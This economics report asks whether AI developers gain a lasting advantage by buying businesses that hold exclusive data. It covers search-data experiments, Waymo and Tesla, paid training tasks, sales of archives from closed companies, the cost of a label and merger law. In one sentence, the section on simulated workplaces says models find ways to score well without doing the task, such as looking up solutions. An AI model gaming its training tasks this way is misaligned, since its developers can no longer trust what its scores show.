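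Drug development comes closest to meeting the conditions. A compound that damaged the liver in 2010 will still do so in 2030, and the company that tested it may be the only one that knows. Because the data are used for research, their value need not level off as the value of forecasting data does in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. The main doubts are that a company may test only a few dozen drugs in people over many years, and that the reasons one cancer drug failed may reveal little about a drug for asthma. To gain a lasting lead, an AI developer would probably need the records of several large drug companies, far more than a young startup such as Coefficient Bio could supply.

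## What studies have measured about the value of more data

The economic models don't establish how steep real learning curves are or how soon they flatten. Most measurements come from web search, where a click on a result yields an outcome label within seconds, based on whether the user returns to the list.

### How much click data improve search results

Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, agreed to an experiment in which only the amount of data varied. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, sampled 5,000 of the queries German users made during one week in April 2020. Cliqz ran the same algorithm on each query with 12 amounts of data, from its full record of past clicks down to 0.1% of it. People then rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

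| Queries, ranked by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

Raters judged Cliqz's results about as good as Google's for popular queries. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse, while Google's were only slightly worse. The two rarest groups of queries made up 74% of traffic, so an entrant could match the leader on every common query and still do worse on most searches. An entrant in tax preparation could have the same problem if most clients' returns have at least one unusual item.

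The experiment may exaggerate how much rare queries gain from the last part of the data. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A link with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a link with a single click lost it at every level below 100%. Deleting half the records at random would have kept about half of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues, however, think their results understate the value of data, mainly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. Retraining on less data would probably have made the algorithm worse.

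The experiment also could not show whether Google's data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

For a larger competitor, the gain seems to be small. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used logs from Microsoft's Bing to follow 43,991 queries that had not appeared in the previous year. They measured how often users clicked on the top result as searches for each query accumulated. To separate learning from changes in who was searching, they counted only the improvement that came from changes to the top result. The curve they fitted is:

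click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, α is the starting rate, β is the value of additional data, and θ determines how fast the gains diminish. If θ were 1, the curve would be logarithmic, and every doubling of the data would add the same amount. The estimates were β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.946, so the curve is close to logarithmic. Going from 10 searches to 100 adds about 1.6 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.0. The curve never flattens, but each further gain of about two points takes ten times as much data.

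Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% with Google's data. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it requires strong assumptions. They also had to extrapolate from new queries to ones with far more searches. The slope of the Bing curve is similar to earlier findings, though. By their reading, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) found a gain of about two points between 300 and 1,900 searches, while the Bing curve implies a gain of 1.5 points over the same range.

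The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible because Cliqz had few users, so more data would still improve its results a lot for most queries, while Bing already had a lot of data. An AI developer with no accounting data might therefore gain a great deal from buying one accounting firm and much less from buying a second.

Data about individual users can also make the data from everyone else more useful. Schäfer and Sapi studied this effect in Yahoo's search data in *Complementarities in learning from data*. A 2019 draft, *Data Network Effects*, describes about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. Quality was measured as the share of searches that ended with a click on the top result. Among queries that started at 25% and received 10,000 searches, quality rose by about 8 percentage points where Yahoo knew a lot about the people searching and by 4.8 points where it knew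 less.

This is probably because a click is more informative when the search engine can tell what kind of person made it. However, nobody assigned users to queries at random, and queries popular with frequent users may be easier to improve for other reasons. If the effect is real, it favours businesses that keep long records of each client. For example, an accountant's correction to a tax return that reports rental income is easier to interpret alongside that client's returns for the previous five years.

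### Whether better results win users

Even a better search engine may not gain many users. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people in the United States, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users in it accepted. After the two weeks, when the payment no longer depended on their choice, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing.

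For some of the people who had switched, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results. They rated the results as less relevant, but the reversal lowered Bing's share of use in this group by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the fall could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of 9 points.

When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Google's click data to Bing, Google's market share stayed at 88.9% after rounding. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose a search engine reduced Google's share by about 15 points. Familiarity with the product had a much larger effect than the improvement in quality that extra data could provide. The study covered only desktop computers, and participants were better educated and richer than average. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, three of the five economists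 had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits.

These results undermine the claim that better models bring in more business, at least in search. They also conflict with the assumption in Aridor and colleagues' simulations that nearly every customer notices a small lead. Business customers may be more sensitive to quality than people using a free search engine. An accounting firm pays its staff to fix a system's mistakes, so it can calculate how much a lower error rate would save. But the firm also has to try the better system before it can do this, and a developer that owns the firm can require it to try.

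### Longer histories or more products

Amazon's sales forecasts show that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, distinguish the number of products in a category (N) from the number of periods for which each has been on sale (T). In theory, more of either should help, with relative forecast errors shrinking in line with:

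1/√N + 1/√T

Suppose a category has 100 products, each with 25 weeks of sales. The two terms are 0.1 and 0.2. Quadrupling the number of products would cut the total from 0.3 to 0.25, and quadrupling the length of the histories would cut it to 0.2.

Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as the company collected a longer history of data on it, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also became more accurate over the years for reasons that neither factor explained. Bajari and colleagues attribute this to new models and better technology, which a competitor could also develop.

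In a roll-up, the number of clients is roughly like the number of products in retail forecasting, and the number of years a client has stayed is like the length of a product's history. Tax work differs from retail forecasting, though, because a forecast depends on how one product sells, while the rules for rental income are the same for every landlord. If the two were alike, a group of 50 accounting firms would learn little more about a given client than a single firm with equally long records. Tencent's CodeBuddy, whose gains carried over to outside programmers, is probably a better guide to tasks that many customers share.

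### How old data lose value

Changes in how long search engines keep their logs have also been used to test whether old records matter. Under pressure from European privacy regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) examined whether British users then had to repeat their searches more often, as measured by the share who went straight from one search site to another. It compared the engine that had changed its policy with those that had not, and found no significant effect from the cuts or from Yahoo's 2011 decision to keep logs for 18 months.

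The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. An average search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine. In the two-month comparison for Yahoo, the estimated change was −0.015 percentage points with a standard error of 0.122, so the true change could plausibly have been a rise of 0.22 points, or about a quarter of the average. The two-month estimate for Bing is more precise, and the largest plausible rise is only about 0.03 points.

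The companies may also have kept most of what was useful. The new policies mainly required them to anonymise old logs, for example by deleting the internet address attached to each search. A search engine can do this and still have a record of which links people clicked for each query. But it would lose the long user histories that mattered in Schäfer and Sapi's study. Yahoo gave personalisation as its reason for returning to longer storage.

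Ageing alone is unlikely to explain why Chiou and Tucker found so little effect. If search logs aged as fast as the world news posts that Valavi and colleagues studied, with a half-life of about three years, the most recent 3 months would still hold only about a quarter of the value of 13 months of logs. Cutting the past searches for a query from 1,000 to 250 lowers its click-through rate by about 1.1 points on the curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted, which might be too small a loss to show up in how often people repeat a search. Diminishing returns are a better explanation than rapid ageing, unless the logs lost little when the companies anonymised them.

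How fast text loses value seems to depend on how often something new happens. Valavi and colleagues found a half-life of 67 years for posts about relationships, 27 for films, 8 for Reddit as a whole and 4.6 for politics. The half-life was 6.9 years for posts about American football and 3.7 for professional basketball. The researchers point out that football teams played 16 games a season and basketball teams 82. Baseball teams play 162, but posts about baseball kept their value longer than those about basketball, perhaps because baseball players have longer careers.

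Some old data become useful again. The value of hockey posts rose and fell with the season. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), an earlier study that used the same method, mentions similar cycles in topics such as fashion. Tax work is seasonal too, so last spring's corrections may help more next spring than in October.

### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs its whole self-driving service and operates its own taxis. Tesla, by comparison, collects far more data from its customers, who buy its cars and use its driving software under their own supervision.

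| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of data in 2025 | Its own taxis in selected cities | Customers' cars, on almost any road |
| Miles driven | 127 million with nobody at the wheel, by September 2025 | More than 6 billion with a driver supervising, by the end of 2025 |
| Taxi service without staff in the car | Since 2020 | Since January 2026, on a small scale |

Tesla's customers had driven nearly 50 times as far as Waymo's cars, but Waymo had already been carrying passengers without a driver for years. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. By Waymo's count, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Tesla publishes crash rates for its supervised software, but these measure the software and an attentive driver together, so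 they don't show how safe the car would be without the driver. These figures are from 2025, and both companies have driven much further since.

Waymo has an advantage in data because it sees what happens when nobody intervenes. If a Tesla driver brakes because a cyclist is close, Tesla learns that the driver was worried, or perhaps just impatient, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. An accountant's correction is similarly ambiguous. Waymo can also choose where its cars drive, send them back to a difficult junction, and inspect a car after every incident.

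Quantity still matters for the rarest events. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. That is too few to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Over 6 billion miles, the expected number is about 70, and near misses are much more common. Tesla can search its fleet for examples of events that Waymo's cars may never have encountered, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

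The comparison cannot isolate the effect of owning the service, because the companies also made different technical choices. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar and use detailed maps of each city, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo also began in 2009, as a Google project. At most, the comparison shows that a huge quantity of supervised driving was not enough to put Tesla ahead by 2025. Tesla's decision to start its own taxi service suggests that it also needed an operation under its control, though it also stood to earn fares.

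### From search to AI agents

Exclusive data could be more or less valuable to an AI agent than to a web search engine, because their work differs. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues argue in *Contested Ground* (2025) that data feedback loops are weaker in generative AI than they were in search. Users' exchanges with a model are more complex than clicks, so a system that learns from them automatically is harder to design. Repeatedly training on text written by earlier models can also amplify those models' errors.

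Asoni and colleagues expect that this could change as products rely more on proprietary data. They wrote in mid-2025, when most people used AI as a personal assistant. Agents that work inside a business leave fuller records than chats do. One of the four researchers has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised Microsoft and other technology companies on competition cases.

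Those records are harder to use because the tasks are long. A click gives a search engine evidence about one ranked list. An agent that builds an online shop may take hundreds of steps, and if sales are poor, the cause could be any of those steps or something else. Reliable labels are also rarer. In the example of the firm that files 10,000 tax returns, only 740 had them, whereas almost every search produces some evidence. Measurements from search may therefore overstate how much a model can learn from a given number of agent tasks.

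On the other hand, small improvements are worth more on long tasks. A gain of 1.3 points in search results matters little to someone who can click on the second link instead. But if an agent has to get 50 independent steps right, raising its accuracy on each from 98% to 99.3% increases its chance of finishing without an error from 36% to 70%, which customers would probably notice.

General models also weaken the advantage that Google had over Cliqz. Cliqz did badly on rare queries because few people had asked them before. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked in those words before, because it has learned from related text. An entrant that starts with such a model should need less data from its own customers to handle unusual requests. It would still be behind on matters that the model cannot infer from public text, such as how one company records its expenses.

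Developers reported larger gains for CodeBuddy, Cursor's Tab model and Grok 4.5 than those measured in search. These gains are less reliable, because the developers changed other things at the same time or could raise the score by showing fewer suggestions. Tencent's test is the closest to the Cliqz experiment because it directly varied the amount of training data, but it did not check whether the code worked.

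## How rivals get round a data lead, and what ownership costs

A developer can train a model to do accounting without owning an accounting firm. It can buy practice tasks from specialist suppliers, hire experts, buy the old emails of bankrupt companies, or train on a leading model's answers. These substitutes mostly cost less than buying a business. They work least well for replacing data on results that arrive late and that a business keeps private.

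### Simulated workplaces

A reinforcement learning environment for office work is usually a copy of a program, such as a spreadsheet or a customer database, filled with invented records. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, the instruction might ask for revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. One interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging service Slack costs around $300,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and the buyer can reuse it for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, who counted more than 35 suppliers in January 2026.

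Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimated that it actually spent tens of millions, and that this would likely grow three to five times into 2026. Even $1 billion is far less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing for research in 2026.

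Quality limits this market more than money does. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, such as looking up the solution, and suppliers need many rounds of testing to prevent this. A model also learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves, so some buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published by the supplier Mechanize, argues that good tasks need full-time experts who spend months on them, though Mechanize has an interest in saying so. It estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad task that cost $200 wastes twelve times its price in computing.

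Invented records are also too tidy. A supplier can create 500 imaginary taxpayers, but it has to guess which papers real clients lose and which questions they misunderstand. Software is easier to simulate. Kourabi and Patel describe a method in which a language model inserts errors into working programs and tests confirm that something has broken. The original code provides a known solution. A developer could also put mistakes into correct tax returns, but only those that it or its model could think of.

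### Paid experts

Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write tasks, solutions and marking schemes. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to US press coverage cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of this came from model developers, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of it to the experts. In November its chief executive, Foody, announced a valuation of $20 billion and a network of more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026).

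Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it is seeking Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Rivals can therefore hire from the same pool, and a supplier that has learned to write good tax tasks for one developer can write similar ones for another. Sharing a supplier also has risks. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach.

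Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it. A hired accountant brings the first kind of knowledge but little of the second. An accountant can also predict, but not know, whether the tax authority would accept a deduction. For many trades, nobody has published a test. Mercor, which earns money by filling such gaps, reports in *A benchmark map of the US economy* that public AI benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. Developers' private tests probably cover more.

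### Records from closed companies

In August 2026 Google won an auction for the data of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying in May. Google bid $10 million and Mercor bid $7.5 million, according to 虎嗅's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026). Early reports counted 600 million emails and chat messages, or 1.67 cents each. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a later court filing that listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, which puts the price closer to 0.4 cents each.

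Failed startups have far less to sell. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps $15,000 for files and messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, task records and email, according to a Forbes report in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. The market is growing fast. Protege, which helps firms sell such data, had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026).

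These archives can show a whole piece of work. For example, a support ticket might record that an employee cannot log in, a chat might show engineers discussing the cause, and the code history might contain the fix. But the buyer cannot ask a closed company for missing details or for next year's records, and old records lose value. Like other stored data, the archives also rarely include corrections to an AI system.

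Privacy terms can remove some of the most useful parts of a purchased archive. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data and their safety and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor review the rest, before the judge approved the sale on 17 November. The safety records might have been among the best outcome labels in the archive, because such records can show which decisions went wrong.

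MIT Technology Review noted that nobody has published a test comparing training on such archives with the alternatives. The prices therefore reflect what buyers hope the records are worth.

### Licences from working companies

A licence from a company that is still operating can supply new records every year. Brokers have offered companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Google has invited some Android app makers to sell it their code on non-exclusive terms, but the prices are secret. AI developers also work with companies that know an industry's software, as Anthropic does with Benchling in biology. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help design training tasks.

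However, the holder of the records can refuse to sell. Warmly, a startup that makes AI agents, turned down as much as $300,000 from Mercor, according to 财联社. The law may also close parts of this market, as it already does for US tax records. A bill in Washington state would stop employers from selling workers' records, even anonymized ones, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). The bill's sponsors also want to restrict employers from training their own models on such records, so the bill could limit owners as much as buyers.

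### Distillation and better general models

Suppose a leader's model prepares tax returns unusually well. A rival can distil it by writing 10,000 imaginary cases, paying for the model's answers and training its own model on them. The rival gets some of the benefit of the leader's data without seeing any real returns. But it also copies the leader's mistakes, and it learns only about the cases it asks about. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing ones, but such copying is difficult to detect.

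From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* uses distillation to argue that data advantages in AI do not last. ChatGPT owed its friendly manner to human feedback, and every major developer soon copied it. Almost all of them also copied the search company Perplexity, which did well by connecting language models to an index of the web. Distillation was one reason for this, and another was that people posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that its style entered the public training data. The essay adds that the first company to automate a business process has to work out how to collect the data, while later ones can copy its method. It also cites diminishing returns to data, which the investor Martin Casado says favour challengers.

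However, both examples are features that anyone can see by using the product. The results of long projects are harder to observe. A developer might own an engineering firm with records of 200 bridges, including which ones went over budget and why. Advice from the developer's model about the next bridge would not reveal those records, and a rival would have to wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

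This reply is only partly right, because a rival could still ask the owner's model to rank thousands of invented bridge plans by their risk of going over budget, then train its own model on the rankings. The rival's model would pick up some of the judgment that the owner's model learned from the records, even though the rival never saw them. The owner can prevent this by keeping the model inside the engineering firm and selling only finished designs. But it would then give up the income from selling access to the model, which is most developers' main business.

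Better general models also reduce the need for private records, except those containing facts that public text does not reveal. Foody says companies can adapt an open model with a fraction of the resources that leading developers use. A stronger model can also learn from practice tasks that were too hard to be useful to its predecessor, because it occasionally succeeds at them.

### The burden of running a business

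An AI developer that buys an accounting firm ties up money for years in leases, staff and client relationships, most of which do nothing to improve its model. It could have spent that money on computing. It may recover the price by selling the firm, but buyers will pay less if clients or senior accountants have left.

Running the firm also takes skills that AI developers have had little reason to learn, such as keeping experienced partners and meeting filing deadlines. Suppliers of training tasks told Barber and Denain that even managing contractors and checking their work was harder than finding them. OpenAI has so far left Thrive Holdings to run the accounting firms.

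A software supplier can limit its liability for errors by contract, but an accounting firm is responsible for the returns it prepares. The IRS can fine a preparer $1,000 or more for a return that understates tax on unreasonable grounds, and the client may also sue. Experiments are therefore more expensive for a developer that owns the firm. If it sends half the returns through an untested version of its software, it may have to pay for that version's mistakes. Holding the firm in a separate company may limit the financial loss but would do less to protect the developer's reputation.

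Customers may leave if the new owner competes with them. Scale AI, which supplied training data to most leading developers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta's takeover, several developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted. Suppliers can leave too, as OpenAI threatened to do at Cursor. A law firm that advises software companies would be much more likely to lose clients than an accounting firm that serves households, since households do not compete with AI developers.

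### Who may own a law or accounting firm

In most of the United States, an AI developer cannot buy a law firm. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow, bars lawyers from practising for profit in a firm that non-lawyers partly own. Arizona has licensed firms with outside owners since 2021, and England and Wales allow outside ownership under the Legal Services Act 2007. Elsewhere, an investor can own a separate company that supplies a law firm with software, offices and support staff. The lawyers then keep control of the client files, so the developer again has only an outside supplier's access to the data.

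Accounting is more open to outside owners. US states generally require licensed accountants to hold a majority of any firm that audits accounts, but they do not apply this rule to a business that only prepares tax returns or gives advice. Private equity firms therefore often split an accounting firm in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the investors buy the rest and supply the practice with staff and offices for a fee. A developer that bought a firm this way would own the tax work but have no automatic right to the audit files. Auditors must also be independent of the companies they audit, which could force the practice to give up clients that have close business ties to the developer.

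### What a labelled task costs

Half the clients of the hypothetical firm that files 10,000 returns a year might consent to training. If second accountants repeat 500 of those clients' returns, and half of the 240 labels from the IRS also concern those clients, the firm produces 620 reliable labels a year. A developer could buy this firm or commission 620 tasks a year from a supplier.

| Input | Value | Basis |
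|---|---|---|
| Price of the firm | $5 million | Assumed: one year's fees at $500 per return |
| Return the developer wants on that money | $1 million a year | Assumed: 20% |
| The firm's profit | $500,000 a year | Assumed: 10% of fees |
| Second accountants | $300,000 a year | 4,000 hours at an assumed $75 |
| Recording, cleaning and matching data | $400,000 a year | Assumed |
| One commissioned task | $1,000 | Assumed, within Barber and Denain's range |
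| A copy of the tax program | $300,000 | Assumed to cost as much as a copy of Slack and last five years |

The profit offsets part of the return that the developer wants, so the cost per label is:

Buying: ($1,000,000 − $500,000 + $300,000 + $400,000) ÷ 620 ≈ $1,900

Commissioning: $1,000 + $300,000 ÷ (5 × 620) ≈ $1,100

Commissioning tasks is cheaper than buying the firm if the developer does not mind its rivals buying the same tasks. Barber and Denain report that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. If the $1,000 is a non-exclusive price, exclusive tasks would cost $4,400 to $5,500 each, and buying the firm would be cheaper. Neither an exclusive deal nor an acquisition would stop a rival from getting similar tasks elsewhere.

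The firm's profits matter as much as the price of tasks. If AI raises the annual profit by $500,000, the cost of an owned label falls to about $1,100, and if the increase is $1.2 million, the labels are free. If a tenth of the clients leave and the firm cannot cut its costs, the profit disappears and each label costs about $2,800.

A developer could get most of these labels without owning a firm, by paying an independent one to repeat 500 returns for clients who agree. Without the repeated returns, the owner would spend $900,000 a year on the 120 labels from the IRS, or $7,500 each.

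The calculation leaves out the accountants' own corrections, about 22,500 a year for the consenting clients. If engineers could confirm a tenth of them at no extra cost, the average cost per label would fall to about $420, although a model learns less from a label for one field than from a fully checked return. The case for buying this firm therefore depends heavily on how cheaply engineers can sort the corrections.

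## Whether merger law would stop the acquisitions

US and EU merger law would probably allow most of the purchases that AI developers have made so far. The businesses are small, and their competitors can get AI models from several other developers. The law would be a bigger obstacle if a developer with a dominant model bought a business whose data or customers nobody else could replace.

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the EU forbids those that would significantly impede it. When two competitors merge, an authority can start from their combined market share. In a vertical merger, such as an AI developer buying an accounting firm, neither company's market share changes, so the authority has to show how the merged company could use one business to harm the other's rivals.

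### Ability, incentive and efficiencies

Authorities ask whether the merged company could foreclose rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and how much competition would suffer. The EU set out these steps in its 2008 guidelines, as PYMNTS's *Incentives to foreclose* explains. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted new guidelines for all types of merger on 7 December 2026, and that they will apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027. The Commission's April draft, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), describes the steps at length, though the final wording may differ.

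In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department review mergers under guidelines from 2023. In February 2025, both agencies chose to keep them, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden era merger guidelines*. The guidelines warn against mergers that let a company limit access to something its rivals need to compete.

To foreclose a rival, a company needs a technical way to do it and considerable market power. An AI developer could refuse to supply a competing accounting group, or give its own firms a better version of the model. Neither would do the group much harm if it could switch to another developer's model. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024 users would have preferred the top-ranked model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55% of the time. The group would still have to test a new model on its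 own returns, and it might lose some accuracy at first.

### When cutting off a rival pays

Suppose a developer sells $10 million of model access a year to an accounting group with $200 million of revenue, and earns a 50% margin on those sales. The developer also owns accounting firms that compete with the group. If it cuts the group off, some of the group's clients may move to the developer's firms, which earn 30% on the extra business. With d as the share of the group's revenue that moves:

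Loss = 50% × $10 million = $5 million

Gain = 30% × $200 million × d = $60 million × d

Cutting the group off pays only if d is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8.3%. That is $16.7 million of business.

The draft EU guidelines calculate d from the departure rate, which is the share of the rival's customers who leave it, and the diversion ratio, which is the share of those departing customers who go to the merged company. The table uses invented values for both.

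| Situation | Departure rate | Diversion ratio | Revenue that moves | Profit gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group switches to a similar model | 2% | 20% | $0.8 million | $0.24 million | −$4.8 million |
| No similar model exists, and the developer's firms are the main alternative | 30% | 40% | $24 million | $7.2 million | +$2.2 million |
| No similar model exists, but the developer's firms have 1% of the market | 30% | 1% | $0.6 million | $0.18 million | −$4.8 million |

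The result therefore depends first on whether the rival can switch models. It also depends on the size of the developer's own firms, because authorities often use market shares to estimate where customers would go. Thrive Holdings' accounting group, Current, has less than 1% of the market, so even if a rival lost every client, Current could expect to gain less than 1% of them. It would need 8.3%. Its share could be higher in one city, or for an unusual kind of return that few firms handle.

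Partial foreclosure can be profitable even when a complete cut-off is not. If the developer only delays the group's access to its newest model, and the group still buys 90% as much, the developer loses $0.5 million instead of $5 million. It then needs only about 0.8% of the group's revenue to move.

Clients who move also bring data. If the group charges $500 per tax return, its revenue comes from 400,000 returns, and the developer's firms would make $150 in profit on each one that moved. If the records from each return were worth another $50 for training, the threshold for a complete cut-off would fall from 8.3% to 6.25%. To halve the threshold, the data would have to be worth $150 per return, as much as the profit.

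The sum leaves out later gains. The European Commission's draft says a company may have an incentive to foreclose rivals even when none is apparent from current margins and diversion ratios. It gives particular weight to long-term incentives in markets where companies need a minimum amount of data or customers, and where an early lead reinforces itself. A developer might accept a loss this year to deprive a rival of the corrections it needs to improve. An authority would still need evidence that this was likely, such as internal documents, and the measured returns to data are often modest.

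Efficiencies count in the merger's favour. In the example, the group spends 5% of its revenue on the model, and half of that is the developer's margin. A firm owned by the developer could get the model at cost, saving up to 2.5% of revenue, and might pass some of the saving on to clients. Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust agencies launch vertical merger guidelines* notes that US guidelines from 2020 emphasised such savings. The FTC later withdrew its approval of the guidelines because it considered their economics unsound.

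A developer could also argue that its firms' data would improve the model for everyone. The draft EU guidelines recognise benefits to innovation that take time to appear, but the merging companies must show that customers would gain and that this gain depends on the merger. The second condition is hard to meet if a licence or partnership would provide similar data.

### What the main cases settled

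**AT&T/Time Warner (2018–2019).** AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, bought Time Warner, the owner of CNN and HBO. The Justice Department argued that the merger would give AT&T more bargaining power over other distributors. If talks failed and a distributor lost CNN, some of its customers would switch to DirecTV, so AT&T would have less to lose from failed talks and could charge more. The government's economist used a version of the incentive sum to estimate the price increase.

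The trial judge found the estimates of departing customers and profit margins unreliable. The channels had also offered distributors seven years of arbitration, with no blackouts during arbitration. The government's own economist accepted that the merger would save AT&T's customers about $352 million a year. The appeals court upheld the ruling and confirmed that the government cannot presume harm from market shares in a vertical case. An authority that challenged a developer's purchase of an accounting group would therefore need good evidence for each number in its calculation.

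**Illumina/Grail (2021–2024).** Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines, and Grail makes a blood test that looks for many types of cancer. All of Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines. An FTC judge ruled for Illumina, but the commissioners overruled him and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. A federal appeals court accepted their finding that Illumina had the ability and incentive to foreclose Grail's rivals, even though most of the competing tests were not yet on sale.

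The court nevertheless sent the case back to the FTC because the FTC had held Illumina to too high a standard. Illumina had offered Grail's competitors supplies for 12 years on equal terms, and the FTC had required it to prove that this offer would remove all of the harm. The court held that Illumina only had to show that any remaining harm would not be substantial. Illumina gave up Grail anyway. The case shows that US law can protect competition in a product that is still in development, at least where an input has no substitute.

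**UnitedHealth/Change (2022).** UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, agreed to buy Change Healthcare, which passes claims between doctors and insurers. About half of Americans' health insurance claims went through Change each year, according to WTOP's *Judge outlines holes in DOJ suit to stop UnitedHealth deal* (2022). The government said UnitedHealth would use rival insurers' data for its own benefit and withhold innovations from those insurers. Collins (2023) calls the allegation about data an "information conduit" claim, to distinguish it from ordinary foreclosure. The companies also competed in software that checks claims, where together they would have had over 90% of the market.

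The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2022) rejected every claim. It found that selling Change's claims-checking business to the investment firm TPG would restore competition there. The judge also concluded that UnitedHealth had more to gain from protecting customers' information than from misusing it.

The government had evidence that UnitedHealth was interested in Change's data. ProPublica reports that the consultancy McKinsey had told UnitedHealth it could use Change's claims data to improve its own insurance plans, and that UnitedHealth's deal team repeated the idea to the chief executive. The judge dismissed the documents as "mere references to data and data rights". He gave more weight to executives' testimony and to the lack of any known breach of the company's existing firewalls. ProPublica adds that the trial did not explore an earlier scandal, in which New York's attorney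 general found that UnitedHealth had helped manipulate a database used to set insurance payments. The Justice Department appealed but later dropped the appeal.

The EU draft is more sceptical of such assurances. It gives little weight to reputation without verifiable evidence, and little to contracts, because companies can renegotiate them. A contract would prevent foreclosure only if it covered every practical way of harming a rival, and if the rival could observe a breach and prove it in time for a court to help. Few contracts for access to an AI model are likely to meet that standard. The draft also treats access to rivals' sensitive information as a possible harm in its own right. It cites the music company Universal's purchase of Downtown, which would have let Universal see competing labels' contracts with artists.

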